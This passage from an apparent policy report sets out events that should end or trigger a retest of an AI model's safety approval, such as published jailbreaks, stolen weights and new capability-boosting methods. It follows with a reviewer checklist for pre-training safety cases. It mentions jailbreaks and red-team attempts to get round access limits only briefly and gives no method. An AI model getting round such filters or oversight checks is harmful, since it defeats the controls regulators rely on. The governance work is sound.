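| The trained model scores outside the forecast's 90% range | The developer delays release, explains the error and makes a new forecast |
| A new method raises the model's score by more than the case allowed for the whole period | The developer restricts access at once and retests within a month |
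| The price of running the model halves | The developer retests with the larger budget that the actor can now afford |
| The developer wants to sell fine-tuning, raise token limits or connect new tools | It retests before making the change |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the filters | The developer repairs them within the stated response time or withdraws access |
| Someone steals the weights, or an audit finds that security is weaker than the case assumed | The approval ends, and any new case must assume unrestricted access |
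| The retest date passes without a result | The approval lapses automatically |

The automatic lapse puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without it, a regulator would have to prove that the model had become dangerous, using tests that the developer had not run. A developer might object that customers can't build a business on a product that could disappear in six months. The regulator could partly address this by first requiring lower token limits or closing access to risky features, and withdrawing the whole model only if those steps were not enough.

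For released weights, the events in the table can only inform decisions about the next model.

### A reviewer's checklist

Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the assumptions behind a developer's evaluations. In their view, a developer that cannot justify its assumptions should still run the tests, but should not use the results to argue that a system is safe. A reviewer of a pre-training case can apply the same approach to later gains by asking these questions:

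1. **Whose gains does the case cover?** It should name the actor, the access, the budget and the dates, and explain why no more dangerous actor is plausible.
2. **Do the tests cover the relevant routes to harm?** A low score is reassuring only if an attacker would need the tested abilities.
3. **Could someone else repeat the forecast's protocol?** The developer should specify the tasks, scaffold, token budget, number of answers and feedback.
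4. **Does the starting score already include any of the later gains?** If it does, the developer may have counted them twice.
5. **Where does the estimate of each gain come from?** Data from another field, an older model or a test that few people tried to improve may be a poor guide.
6. **How did the developer combine the gains?** The reviewer should check whether another reasonable assumption about overlap would change the decision.
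7. **How accurate were earlier forecasts made in the same way?** If there is no track record, the range should be wider.
8. **What chance of passing the threshold does the case accept, and who chose it?** The answer should depend on the harm that would follow.
9. **Which limits on access does the margin depend on?** A red team should have tried to get around them, and the case should include the chance that someone steals the weights.
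10. **What would end the approval?** The case should give dates and measurable events, say who watches for them, and show that the developer can respond in time.
11. **Who checked the answers?** At least one reviewer should have access to the underlying results and no financial interest in the model's release.
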